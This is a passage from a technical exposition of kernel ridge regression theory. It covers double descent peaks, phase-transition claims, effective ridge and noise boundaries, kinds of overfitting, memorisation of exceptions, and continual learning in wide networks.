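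This argument treats errors as independent noise, which is only approximately true. There are two other derivations, though neither is a proof. Sollich, in *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, derived an equivalent formula by adding one training example at a time and averaging the numerator and denominator of each update separately. Canatar and colleagues used the replica method from the physics of disordered materials, which obtains the average logarithm of a normalising constant by studying several copies of the system that share the same data. They assumed that the copies are interchangeable and that the error on a random input is Gaussian.

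Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, proved the formula with explicit error bounds at finite n. Their proof splits the eigenfunctions into two groups. Those with large eigenvalues must not take extreme values too often, and the rest must contribute a nearly constant diagonal to the kernel matrix. *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) argues that such conditions are hard to verify for many common kernels. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021) proves a related result for Gaussian features and shows cases where actual learning curves depart from it. Misiakiewicz and Saeed write λ* for κ/n and include the noise in the test error, so their result is E + σ².

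Their paper also supports a way to estimate the error without finding any eigenfunctions. In the replica calculation, the mean squared training error equals (λ/κ)²(E + σ²), and κ is approximately n divided by the trace of (K + λI)⁻¹. Together these give

E + σ² ≈ n yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y / [Tr (K + λI)⁻¹]²

This is the generalised cross-validation estimator. Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved that, under the same conditions, it is accurate across a range of ridges that includes zero. It uses only the training data, so it is suitable for finding the best ridge at the current n. Predicting the error at a larger n still requires the eigenvalues and the target coefficients.

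### Where the variance can diverge

The error can become infinite only if Γ reaches 1. Rearranging the equation for κ gives

1 − Γ = λ/κ + κ Σₖ ηₖ/(κ + nηₖ)²

With a positive ridge, both terms on the right are positive, so the error is finite for every n. At zero ridge, both terms vanish only when n equals M, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so they never vanish together if M is infinite. When M is finite, B vanishes faster than 1 − Γ at n = M, so the error diverges there only if there is noise.

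Components of the target along functions with zero eigenvalue act as noise. The kernel cannot fit them, so their mean square adds both to σ² in the formula and to the final error. Canatar and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear target in 960 dimensions and a kernel that used only 800 of them. The test error peaked even though the labels contained no noise.

### The interpolation peak with equal eigenvalues

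Suppose that the kernel has M eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1/M each, and that the target's squared coefficients add up to 1. Linear regression on M uncorrelated inputs is an example. Writing r = n/M for the mode ratio, the equation for κ becomes κ = λ + κ/(κ + r), which is quadratic. Its solution and the resulting error are

κ = ½[(1 + λ − r) + √((1 + λ − r)² + 4λr)]

E = (κ² + σ²r)/((κ + r)² − r)

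The table gives the results for noise of variance 0.5.

| Ridge λ | Mode ratio r | κ | Γ | Test error E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.82 | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.207 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.781 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

A predictor that always outputs zero has an error of 1. With the small ridge, doubling the data from r = 0.5 to r = 1 raises the error to more than twice that. This is the interpolation peak, often called double descent because the error falls, rises and falls again. At r = 1 and λ = 0.01, the noise contributes 2.26 to the error and the signal only 0.05. The larger ridge increases the signal's contribution to 0.33 but reduces the noise's to 0.17.

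The peak occurs where the number of examples, n, equals the number of unknown coefficients, M, because fitting the labels means solving n equations in M unknowns. When n is well below M, many solutions exist and the regression selects the smallest. When n is well above M, no exact solution exists and the noise averages out. Near n = M, there is little or no freedom to choose a smaller solution, and fitting the noise in the labels exactly can require very large coefficients.

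Without a ridge, the error simplifies to

E = 1 − r + σ²r/(1 − r) for r < 1, and E = σ²/(r − 1) for r > 1

With clean labels, the error falls linearly to zero at r = 1, but with any noise it diverges there. Canatar and colleagues simulated linear regression with M = 800 Gaussian features, and the results matched the theoretical curves, including those for positive ridges.

The ridgeless peak does not require Gaussian features. In *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, Holzmüller (2020) proved a lower bound on the error due to noise for M features with any distribution that meets three conditions. The features must have finite second moments and an invertible second-moment matrix, and the n × M feature matrix must have full rank with probability 1. The bound is σ²n/(M + 1 − n) for n ≤ M and σ²M/(n + 1 − M) for n > M. At n = M it equals σ²M, so with 100 features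 and noise of variance 0.5, the expected error is at least 50. Random deep networks with smooth activations such as tanh or GELU meet the conditions if the inputs have a probability density, so designing better features of this kind cannot remove the peak.

### The free energy is singular only at zero ridge

To decide whether the peak is a phase transition, one has to examine the free energy. For the posterior mean, this is the minimum of the kernel regression objective. The expression that Canatar and colleagues derived reduces, for equal eigenvalues and per eigenfunction, to

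F = ½[σ²r/κ + r/(κ + r)]

As the ridge goes to zero, λF approaches zero for r < 1 and σ²(r − 1)/2 for r > 1. The slope of this limit in r jumps from 0 to σ²/2 at r = 1. The regression can fit every label when r < 1, but when r > 1 it cannot fit n − M independent combinations of the noise, each of which adds the same amount to the objective on average.

Canatar and colleagues call this a first-order transition because the first derivative of the free energy jumps. Unlike the first-order transitions described earlier, in which two solutions compete, this one has no metastable state, because the objective is convex and has a single minimum at every r. At zero ridge, the training error is zero up to r = 1 and then rises continuously as σ²(r − 1)/r.

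At positive ridge there is no singularity. The only possible source of one is the square root in κ, which equals

Δ = √((r + λ − 1)² + 4λ)

This is never zero if λ > 0. The full posterior has additional entropy terms, but they are also smooth because they consist of logarithms and ratios of positive smooth functions of κ. Δ has a kink only when λ = 0, because it then becomes |r − 1|.

The noise's contribution to the error is largest at r = 1 + λ, where it equals σ²/[2√λ(√λ + √(1 + λ))]. For small ridges, the peak's height is about σ²/(2√λ) and its width is proportional to √λ. Neither depends on n or M separately. Enlarging the system at fixed r and λ reduces the scatter around the curve but doesn't change its shape, which indicates a crossover. If the ridge shrinks as the system grows, the peak sharpens with size, and one could easily mistake this for a transition at positive ridge.

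### The boundary in the ridge-noise plane

The "phase boundary" that Canatar and colleagues published separates learning curves that have a peak from those that fall steadily. They state explicitly that the free energy is smooth across it. To derive this boundary, insert κ into the error formula and simplify:

E = ½[1 − r − σ² + Δ + (σ² − λ)(1 + λ + r)/Δ]

If σ² ≤ λ, the error falls at every r. If σ² > λ, differentiating with respect to r shows that the error rises wherever

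2(σ² − λ)(1 + λ − r) > Δ²(Δ + 1 − r − λ)

A peak exists if this holds for some r below 1 + λ, so the critical noise variance is

σ_c² = λ + min over 0 ≤ r < 1 + λ of Δ²(Δ + 1 − r − λ)/[2(1 + λ − r)]

For ridges of 1 or more, the minimum is at r = 0 and σ_c² = 2λ + 1. For smaller ridges, a numerical search over r is enough.

| Ridge λ | Noise variance above which a peak appears | Ratio to the ridge |
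|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0086 | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 21 | 2.1 |

Canatar and colleagues also give a closed form for ridges λ < 1, which contains an arctangent. When λ is below about 0.052, the arctangent's argument is negative and the correct angle is in the second quadrant. The standard arctangent function returns a different angle, which at λ = 0.01 would put the boundary at 0.017 instead of 0.077.

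As the ridge goes to zero, the ratio in the last column approaches 9, and for large ridges it approaches 2. A peak therefore appears only if the true noise variance is more than twice the assumed variance, and for small ridges the true variance has to be several times as large. For noise of variance 0.5, the peak disappears once the ridge exceeds about 0.084.

Above the line σ² = 2λ + 1, the error rises from the first examples. Between this line and the boundary, the error first dips and then peaks. The case λ = 0.01, σ² = 0.5 lies in this region, and its error falls to about 0.91 near r = 0.3 before rising.

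A network can overfit even when its learning curve has no peak. With σ² = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the curve falls steadily, but the network still overfits in the strict sense, because its error at r = 1 is 0.73, compared with 0.50 for a ridge of 0.5. The boundary of overfitting is the line λ = σ², well away from the boundary for peaks.

The boundary also applies only to the posterior mean. Sampling a single network adds the average posterior variance, κ − λ, to the error. This variance falls steadily as r grows, so adding it can remove a weak peak in the error but cannot create one.

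### The best ridge and what a peak reveals

For equal eigenvalues, the derivative of the error with respect to the ridge is

∂E/∂λ = 2r(λ − σ²)/Δ³

It is negative for λ < σ² and positive for λ > σ², so the best ridge equals the noise variance at every r. In Bayesian terms, this is because the prior and the assumed noise both have the right scale. The eigenvalues and the target's squared coefficients both sum to 1, so the target is as large as a typical function drawn from the prior. Setting λ = σ² makes the assumed noise variance correct too, so there is no mismatch for a different ridge to correct.

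The error of this correctly specified posterior is exactly κ − λ, its average variance. In the table, the test error at λ = 0.5 and r = 1 is 0.5, which equals κ − λ. Since κ falls steadily as r increases, the error has no peak.

With λ = 0.01, by contrast, the average posterior variance at r = 1 is 0.095, while the squared error is 2.31. The posterior's error bars are far too narrow at r = 1, where its predictions are worst. One can detect this kind of mismatch by comparing the squared error on held-out data with the posterior variance, without computing a whole learning curve. If the held-out labels are noisy, one first has to subtract their noise variance from the squared error.

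The rule λ = σ² depends on the scale of the prior. If the eigenvalues add up to v and the target's squared coefficients add up to S, dividing through by these scales gives a best ridge of σ²v/S. If v is twice S, for example, the best ridge is twice the noise variance. Any part of the target that the kernel cannot express counts towards σ².

*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) notes that Bayesian inference gives a steadily improving learning curve, without peaks, when averaged over problems, whenever the assumed prior is the distribution from which the problems come. A correct noise level alone does not rule out peaks when the eigenvalues are unequal. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes examples by Sollich in which the noise level is right but the kernel's eigenvalues are wrong, and the error still has several peaks. In one of these settings, choosing the noise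 level and the kernel's length scale to maximise the probability of the training labels removed the peaks.

*Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) claims more broadly that double descent may be partly a consequence of how the prior is specified. The calculation for equal eigenvalues supports this for kernel regression, where the mismatch determines whether a peak occurs and the number of examples determines roughly where.

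### A separate peak when the hidden weights are fixed

Finite width can produce a peak with a different cause. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so only the N readout weights are trained. As the ridge goes to zero, the test error diverges at n = N, a load of 1. Unlike the peak for a fixed kernel, this one occurs even with clean labels, and both the bias and the variance diverge. With the best ridge for each width, the peak disappears and the error falls steadily as the network widens.

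In *Double-Descent Curves in Neural Networks*, El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues relate this peak to the NNGP kernel. They calculate how the eigenvalues of the empirical kernel, computed from one draw of the hidden units, spread away from the NNGP eigenvalues as the load increases. At a load of 1, this spread can bring some eigenvalues close to zero, and a small ridge then barely suppresses the noise in the corresponding directions.

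*Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (2026) studies the predictive variance of Bayesian random feature models when the assumed prior and noise distribution may be contaminated. If the variance of the uncontaminated model peaks at some width, the bounds on the contaminated variance peak at the same width. The result assumes that the original peak exists.

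All these results concern readout weights on top of one fixed draw of hidden weights. For a fully Bayesian network, whose posterior also averages over the hidden weights, the rescaled kernel predicts no divergence at a load of 1.

### The critical signal-to-noise ratio

Mei and Montanari also asked when a very wide network of this kind needs a ridge. They took n proportional to the input dimension d and N much larger than d. With so few examples, the network can learn only the linear part of the target, and the nonlinear part acts as noise. They therefore defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the mean square of the linear part divided by the sum of the label noise variance and the mean square of the nonlinear part.

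In simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, the test errors were nearly identical for a linear target with label noise of variance 0.5 and two noise-free targets whose nonlinear parts had the same mean square.

The activation function φ also has linear and nonlinear parts. For a standard Gaussian variable G, let μ₀ be the mean of φ(G) and μ₁ the mean of Gφ(G), and let μ*² be the variance of φ(G) that remains after subtracting its linear part. For ReLU, μ₁² = 0.25 and μ*² = 0.091. The linear part gives the kernel d equal eigenvalues of μ₁²/d. The nonlinear part makes each input more similar to itself but hardly affects its similarity to other inputs, so it adds about μ*² to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. This has the same effect as a ridge, and Mei and Montanari call it self-induced regularisation.

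The critical ratio then follows from the rule for the best ridge. The total effective ridge is λ + μ*², and its best value is μ₁²/SNR, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Hence

best λ = μ₁²/SNR − μ*², or zero if this is negative

The critical signal-to-noise ratio is μ₁²/μ*², which is about 2.75 for ReLU. Zero ridge is optimal above this value, and a positive ridge is optimal below it. The optimal ridge is 0.034 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 and 0.16 at a ratio of 1. Mei and Montanari's expression for the critical ratio contains n/d, but it simplifies to μ₁²/μ*² for every n/d. Their formal proposition has the two inequalities reversed, but their text gives the correct direction. The ridge used here is their λ multiplied by n/d.

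This result means that the true noise variance is not always the best ridge. Suppose the target is linear with mean square 1 and the label noise has variance 0.2. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 5, so the best ridge for a wide ReLU network is zero, and setting λ = 0.2 would make the predictions worse. The prior assigns variance to nonlinear components that the target lacks, which already regularises the linear part more than the noise requires.

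The same reasoning can be used to predict when such a network has a peak near n = d. With no explicit ridge, its effective ridge relative to the linear eigenvalues is 0.091/0.25 = 0.36, so the boundary formula gives a critical noise variance of about 1.5. A peak therefore requires a signal-to-noise ratio below about 0.66. At ratios between 0.66 and 2.75, a network without a ridge overfits in the strict sense, but its learning curve has no peak near n = d.

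The best ridge reaches zero continuously at the critical ratio and then stays there because it cannot be negative. Mei and Montanari call this change a phase transition, but it is not one in the sense used for the free energy. Such a kink can appear in a system of any size, and the posterior at a given positive ridge changes smoothly throughout.

Mei and Montanari's proof assumes that the inputs and the hidden weights are uniformly distributed on spheres, and that the nonlinear part of the target is a random function with no preferred direction. Their simulations suggest that the result also holds for fixed nonlinear targets. They let n, N and d grow in proportion at a positive ridge, then let N/d grow, and only then let the ridge go to zero. The theorem therefore covers networks that almost fit the training labels. They conjecture that the same result holds for networks that fit the labels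 exactly.

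## Real kernels and data: several thresholds, and memorising without harm

When the eigenvalues are equal, the learning curve has one threshold, at n = M. Most kernels have eigenvalues of many sizes, and kernel regression learns their eigenfunctions in decreasing order of eigenvalue. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue η is mostly learned once nη is well above the effective ridge κ. If the eigenvalues form widely separated groups, the learning curve has several steps. If they decline smoothly, the steps disappear, and the harm from label noise depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall.

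### Thresholds at powers of the input dimension

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere of squared radius d, and the kernel depends only on c = x·x′/d, like the NNGP kernel of a fully connected network. The kernel then has a power series K(c) = v₀ + v₁c + v₂c² + … with no negative coefficients. Because rotating the inputs changes neither their distribution nor the kernel, all eigenfunctions of the same polynomial degree k have the same eigenvalue η. There are about dᵏ/k! of them and they share a total variance of about vₖ, so η is about vₖk!/dᵏ. The effective ridge κ is usually of the same order as vₖ at this stage, so nη exceeds κ once n reaches around dᵏ/k!.

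Hu and Lu (2022), in *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime*, proved what happens at each step, for n in fixed proportion to dᵏ/k! as d grows. The error follows the equal-eigenvalue curve with M = dᵏ/k!, but with a different ridge and noise variance:

λₖ = (λ + vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)/vₖ

σₖ² = (σ² + tₖ₊₁ + tₖ₊₂ + …)/tₖ

Here tₖ is the mean square of the target's degree-k part. Canatar and colleagues had already obtained the same reduction with the replica method. Lower degrees drop out because the regression has already learned them. The kernel's higher-degree components act as an extra ridge and the target's act as noise, as the nonlinear components do in Mei and Montanari's analysis.

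The boundary for peaks therefore applies to each step separately. One of Hu and Lu's examples has the kernel K(c) = 1 + c + c²/2 + c³/30, a ridge of 0.0001 and a noise variance of 0.25. The target is z + z² + z³/2 + z⁴/20, where z is the component of the input along one fixed direction. The table shows the formulas' results for this example at d = 100.

| Degree | Number of eigenfunctions | Effective ridge | Effective noise | Noise needed for a peak | Test error after the step |
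|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 0.067 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

The boundary predicts no peak at the first step, a small one at the second and a large one at the third. Hu and Lu's learning curves show this pattern. The third peak is large because the kernel has no terms above degree 3, which leaves only the tiny explicit ridge to regularise the fit. Without those terms, the regression also never learns the quartic part of the target, so an error of 0.06 remains.

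The ReLU kernel is more resistant to peaks. Without an explicit ridge, its effective ridge at the quadratic step is 0.14, so a peak appears there only if the effective noise exceeds about 0.76. The threshold at the linear step is 1.5. The kernel has no cubic term, so any cubic part of the target acts as noise at every sample size. Canatar and colleagues calculated that depth increases the effective ridge at low degrees for the neural tangent kernel of ReLU networks.

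Far from the thresholds, the error due to noise tends to zero, even without an explicit ridge, as long as the kernel has higher-degree terms. The regression then fits every noisy label exactly, with almost no effect on its predictions elsewhere.

### Smooth spectra and three kinds of overfitting

Separate steps appear only when the input dimension is high. If the dimension is fixed and n grows, the groups of eigenvalues merge. For many kernels, the i-th largest eigenvalue then falls roughly as a power law, i⁻ᵃ with a > 1.

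Let J be the rank at which nη equals κ, so that the regression has learned roughly the first J eigenfunctions. The learned fraction of the i-th is 1/(1 + (i/J)ᵃ). At zero ridge, the equation for κ requires these fractions to add up to n, so J is proportional to n. The quantity Γ in the error formula is the sum of their squares divided by n. Replacing the sums with integrals and integrating by parts gives Γ = 1 − 1/a, so the noise contributes

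Γσ²/(1 − Γ) = (a − 1)σ²

to the error, however large n is.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, derived this limit and used it to distinguish three kinds of overfitting as n grows. In benign overfitting, the error above the unavoidable label noise tends to zero. In tempered overfitting it tends to a positive constant, and in catastrophic overfitting it grows without bound. Kernel regression without a ridge is tempered for power-law spectra and catastrophic if the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^(−log i). It is benign only if they decay extremely slowly, for example as 1/(i log² i), and Mallinar and colleagues knew of no common kernel with such a spectrum in fixed dimension.

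For data of dimension D, the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|/w) and the neural tangent kernel of ReLU networks have a = 1 + 1/D. The remaining error is then σ²/D, which is small for high-dimensional data. The Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically. The erf kernel does too by the same criterion, because its power-series coefficients shrink exponentially with degree.

A fixed positive ridge makes the fit benign in all these cases if the kernel can express the target. Mallinar and colleagues checked this by training on pure noise labels. The error tended to zero for a Gaussian kernel with a ridge of 0.1, levelled off for a Laplace kernel without a ridge, and eventually grew for a Gaussian kernel without one. In higher dimensions, this growth began at larger n.

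They also trained deep networks on images with some labels flipped. Networks that fit every label showed tempered overfitting on CIFAR-10. On images of house numbers, stopping training early made the error approach zero as n grew, much as a ridge would. Dimension affects overfitting in networks too. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) reviews a later result for two-layer networks trained on a constant target with flipped labels. Their overfitting is benign when d is larger than about n² log n, but tempered in one dimension.

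If the kernel can express the target, tempered and catastrophic fits also overfit in the strict sense, because adding a ridge would lower their error once n is large enough. A benign fit may still overfit in this sense at any particular n.

### From noiseless to noisy learning rates

The number of learned eigenfunctions, J, also determines how fast the error falls. Suppose that the target's squared coefficients fall as i^−(1+β), with β < 2a. The unlearned part of the target is then proportional to J^−β, and the noise contributes about σ²J/n, so up to constant factors

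E ≈ J^−β + σ²J/n

Without a ridge, J is proportional to n. The error first falls as n^(−β), as if there were no noise, and then levels off when n reaches about σ^(−2/β). With a fixed ridge λ, J grows only as (n/λ)^(1/a), so the regression learns the target more slowly, but the noise contribution vanishes as n grows. With the best ridge for each n, the error falls first as n^(−β) and later as n^(−β/(1+β)).

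Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, derived these rates and used them to reconcile earlier results that had seemed contradictory because some described noiseless data and others noisy data. The change is a crossover and can come very late. With β = 0.34, reducing the standard deviation of the noise tenfold delays the levelling off by a factor of about 800,000.

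In the noisy regime, the best ridge λ scales as n^(1 − a/(1+β)). (Cui and colleagues divide the loss by n, so their ridge is λ/n.) If the target is typical of the prior, its squared coefficients fall as fast as the eigenvalues, so 1 + β = a and the best ridge is constant. This agrees with the Bayesian interpretation, in which the ridge is the noise variance.

### Tests on images

To apply the theory to a dataset of P images, Canatar and colleagues treat those images as the whole input distribution. The eigenvalues then come from the P × P kernel matrix, and each target coefficient is bᵢ = uᵢᵀy/√P, where uᵢ is a unit eigenvector of that matrix and y is the vector of all the labels. With several classes, they compute the error for each class label separately and add the errors.

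This procedure uses the labels of both the test and training images, so it explains a learning curve more than it forecasts one. Label noise adds about σ²/P to every bᵢ², which would make the target look more complicated than it is.

Canatar and colleagues used kernel analysis to predict a neural tangent kernel's error on two MNIST tasks: telling handwritten zeros from ones and eights from nines. The predictions closely matched averages over 50 trials. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but the zero-one labels depended more on the leading eigenfunctions, so the kernel learned them from fewer examples. The same kind of difference explained why a Gaussian kernel learned MNIST faster than CIFAR-10. They also trained a network with 50,000 hidden units on synthetic data with d = 25, and its error followed the kernel prediction until n became large enough for the finite width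 to matter.

Cui and colleagues estimated a and β from the kernel matrix and labels, not from the learning curve. Using a polynomial kernel on images of T-shirts and coats from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, they found values equivalent to a = 1.3 and β = 0.34. With added noise and no ridge, the error fell at the noiseless rate and then levelled off, as predicted. The tests with the best ridge were less decisive because only the noiseless rate appeared in the range they tested on Fashion-MNIST, and the two predicted rates were too similar to tell apart on a dataset of superconductors.

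Images also differ from the spherical model in varying much more along some directions than others. If MNIST images, with d = 784, varied equally in all directions, learning quadratic functions would take about 307,000 examples, over four times the size of the dataset. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, account for the unequal variances without computing a kernel matrix. Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances of the data along its principal directions. For a Gaussian kernel of width w, their approximation assigns a polynomial with degree p₁ in the first direction, p₂ in the second and so on an eigenvalue proportional to

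(γ₁/w²)^p₁ (γ₂/w²)^p₂ …

The eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when the data are Gaussian. If γ/w² is 0.2 in a strong direction and 0.01 in a weak one, the quadratic function of the strong direction has a relative eigenvalue of 0.04, and the linear function of the weak direction has one of 0.01. The kernel therefore learns the quadratic function first, so polynomial degree alone no longer determines the order of learning on such data.

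With target coefficients estimated from the labels, this method accurately predicted learning curves on natural images (CIFAR-5m and ImageNet) and on images of house numbers. It fails when the kernel is too narrow, and for the Laplace and ReLU kernels it also needs the variance to be spread over many directions. It works worse on MNIST than on more complex images, whose principal components are closer to Gaussian, so MNIST is a poor test of a boundary computed this way. The method also correctly predicted the order in which three-layer ReLU networks learned polynomials in training, even though the networks' hidden features changed. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) also studies data of this kind, with power-law variances.

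### Learning a rule and memorising exceptions

Label noise is only a nuisance in the results above, but sometimes exceptions to a rule are worth remembering. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a task that requires both generalisation and memorisation. Inputs are Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. With probability 1 − ε, an input's label follows the rule, which is the sign of the input's component along a fixed direction. Otherwise the label is a fact, chosen as +1 or −1 at random. The training data do not mark which labels are facts. Memorisation error is the fraction of facts for which the trained predictor outputs the wrong sign, and generalisation error is the fraction of new inputs on which it violates the rule.

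When n grows in proportion to d, a kernel method can learn only the linear part of the rule. As in Mei and Montanari's analysis, the only properties of the kernel that matter are the strengths of its linear part, μ₁², and its nonlinear part, μ*².

Their equations imply a simple account of memorisation with squared loss. Let ω be the output that a fit without a particular training example would give for its input. Including the example, with label y, changes the output to

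(λ/κ)ω + (1 − λ/κ)y

The sign is wrong only if ω has the wrong sign and its magnitude exceeds κ/λ − 1. Since κ is at least λ + μ*², κ/λ − 1 goes to infinity as the ridge goes to zero. Every nonlinear kernel therefore memorises all the facts at zero ridge, for any n/d. The nonlinear part of the kernel makes this possible with little effect on new inputs, because it acts almost entirely on the training example.

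A linear model has μ*² = 0, so its capacity is limited. With squared loss and no ridge, it memorises every fact only up to n = d. With hinge loss, which penalises only labels that the model fits by too small a margin, the threshold A = n/d is the solution of

1 = A[½ − ((1 − ε)/π) arctan(A(1 − ε)/π)]

This gives A = 2 when all labels are random and about 3.8 when 10% are facts. The threshold grows as ε^(−1/3) when facts become rare.

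For squared loss, the ridge that minimises generalisation error follows the earlier rule, μ₁²/SNR − μ*² or zero if this is negative, with the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = 2(1 − ε)²/(π − 2(1 − ε)²)

The table gives the results of their equations for ε = 0.1 and n = 2.2d. The last row is for a Gaussian kernel with its width chosen to make μ₁²/μ*² equal to the signal-to-noise ratio, 1.06.

| Kernel | μ₁²/μ*² | Generalisation error, zero ridge | Facts wrong, zero ridge | Generalisation error, best ridge | Facts wrong, best ridge |
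|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Infinite | 22.9% | 20% | 20.8% | 24% |
| erf | 10.6 | 22.1% | 0 | 20.8% | 17% |
| ReLU | 2.75 | 21.2% | 0 | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Gaussian | 1.06 | 20.8% | 0 | 20.8% | 0 |

The lowest generalisation error any method can achieve is 20.1%. With squared loss, the Gaussian kernel memorises every fact and generalises as well as any of these kernels can. Memorising every fact raises the ReLU kernel's generalisation error by only 0.4 percentage points. Kernels with a ratio below 1.06 also memorise everything at their best ridge, but they generalise worse because their nonlinear part regularises the rule too strongly. With hinge loss, no kernel achieves optimal memorisation and optimal generalisation at once, although the trade-off is similar.

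More data improves generalisation without sacrificing memorisation. For squared loss, the generalisation error eventually falls as

√(π − 2(1 − ε)²) / (√2 π(1 − ε)) × (n/d)^(−1/2)

whatever the kernel and ridge. At ε = 0.1 and n = 100d, it is about 3.1%. The best possible error falls as d/n and is about 0.7% at that point, so kernel methods learn the rule slowly. Numerical results led Farné and colleagues to conjecture that hinge loss has the same slow rate whenever there are facts. They leave open whether a network with trainable hidden weights could reach the faster rate while also memorising the facts.

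An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the trade-off, using cats and dogs for the rule and randomly labelled automobiles for the facts. With a Gaussian kernel, the width that generalised best at zero ridge was narrower than the best width with a tuned ridge, but for Gaussian inputs and squared loss, a range of widths can reach the same best error. A second experiment trained a four-layer convolutional network and then refitted only its readout with different ridges. The readout with the lowest test error still recalled all 1,228 random labels. The CIFAR-10 task may be easier than the one in the theoretical model, because automobiles look different from cats and dogs, while the model's inputs don't indicate which labels are facts.

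### Which boundaries separate memorising from generalising

Most of the boundaries for a fixed kernel do not have memorisation on one side and generalisation on the other. At the thresholds near dᵏ/k!, a kernel with higher-degree terms and no ridge fits every label on both sides, and only its generalisation changes. The distinction between benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting concerns how much memorising noise harms generalisation. The linear model's threshold at n = d is a limit on memorisation, and crossing it does not by itself mean that the model has learned the rule.

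The condition μ₁²/μ*² = SNR comes closest, because it involves both memorisation and generalisation. When μ₁²/μ*² is at or below the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the ridge that generalises best is zero and the kernel memorises every fact. Above the SNR, the best ridge is positive and the kernel fails to memorise some facts. Even this change is gradual. In the example, μ₁²/μ*² for the ReLU kernel is more than twice the critical value, yet the kernel still memorises 98.7% of the facts.

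A peak or drop in test error is therefore not enough to justify the name. One must also measure recall of labels that do not follow the rule, at the same ridge and sample size, and show that this recall falls as generalisation improves.

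## Learning two tasks in sequence: a boundary computed from task similarity

When a wide network learns two tasks in sequence, a boundary can appear between memorising and generalising on the second task. On one side, the network retains the first task perfectly and fits every training label of the second, but fails on new inputs for it. On the other, the network forgets part of the first task and generalises on the second. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025) calculated this boundary from the kernel matrices of the two training sets in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*.

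### The two-stage posterior

Each task has n training examples. The network has one hidden layer of N ReLU units, which both tasks use, and a separate readout for each task, a₁ and a₂. The first stage draws the hidden weights w and the readout a₁ from the ordinary posterior for task 1. The second stage leaves a₁ alone and draws new hidden weights w′ and the readout a₂ from

p(w′, a₂ | w, task 2) ∝ exp[ −(1/2λ) Σⱼ (f₂(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² − (N/2)|a₂|² − (d/2) Σᵢ |w′ᵢ|² − (Λd/2) Σᵢ |w′ᵢ − wᵢ|² ]

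The first three terms are the usual likelihood and prior, with σₐ² = σₕ² = 1. The last term penalises changes to the hidden weights, with strength Λ. Such penalties are often used to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys performance on an old one.

In this procedure, the second stage depends on task 1 only through one sampled set of weights. Bayesian updating would instead use the whole posterior from task 1 as the prior for task 2, and would give the same result whichever task came first.

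Shan and colleagues let the ridge λ go to zero, so the network fits every label. They take the proportional limit, with a constant load α, and then let Λ go to infinity. The network then makes the smallest change to its hidden weights needed to fit task 2. If N grew at fixed n instead, the tasks would not interact, because each readout could fit its own labels using the same random hidden layer.

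### Three regimes

Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the sums of squared weights in the two readouts. The behaviour depends on whether the load is below 1, between 1 and a critical value α_c, or above α_c.

| Load | Hidden layer during task 2 | Readout size Q₂ | Training error on task 1 afterwards | Test error on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fixed | Finite, but diverges near 1 | Zero | Finite, but diverges near 1 |
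| 1 to α_c | Changes without affecting task 1 | Grows as √Λ | Zero | Diverges as Λ grows |
| Above α_c | Changes in ways that affect task 1 | Finite | Positive | Finite |

When the load α is below 1, the new readout has more weights than there are labels, so it can fit task 2 without changing the hidden layer. For unrelated tasks with labels of the size the prior expects, Q₂ = 1 − α + α/(1 − α), which is 1.5 at α = 0.5, 9.1 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Q₂ diverges as α approaches 1, which is the peak seen in linear regression on fixed features. The divergence weakens as the tasks become more similar and disappears when they are identical.

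When the load exceeds 1, the hidden layer has to change, but the training error on task 1 stays at zero until the load reaches α_c. Between these two loads, the network fails to generalise on task 2. Shan and colleagues call this failure catastrophic anterograde interference, meaning that earlier learning prevents later learning from generalising.

### Why the readout weights diverge

Let Φ be the n × N matrix of hidden activities that the old hidden weights produce for task 2's inputs. To fit the labels, the activities must change by some δΦ such that (Φ + δΦ)a₂ = y₂. If every change in activity is equally costly, the smallest δΦ has squared size

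|y₂ − Φa₂|² / |a₂|²

and lies entirely along the direction of a₂.

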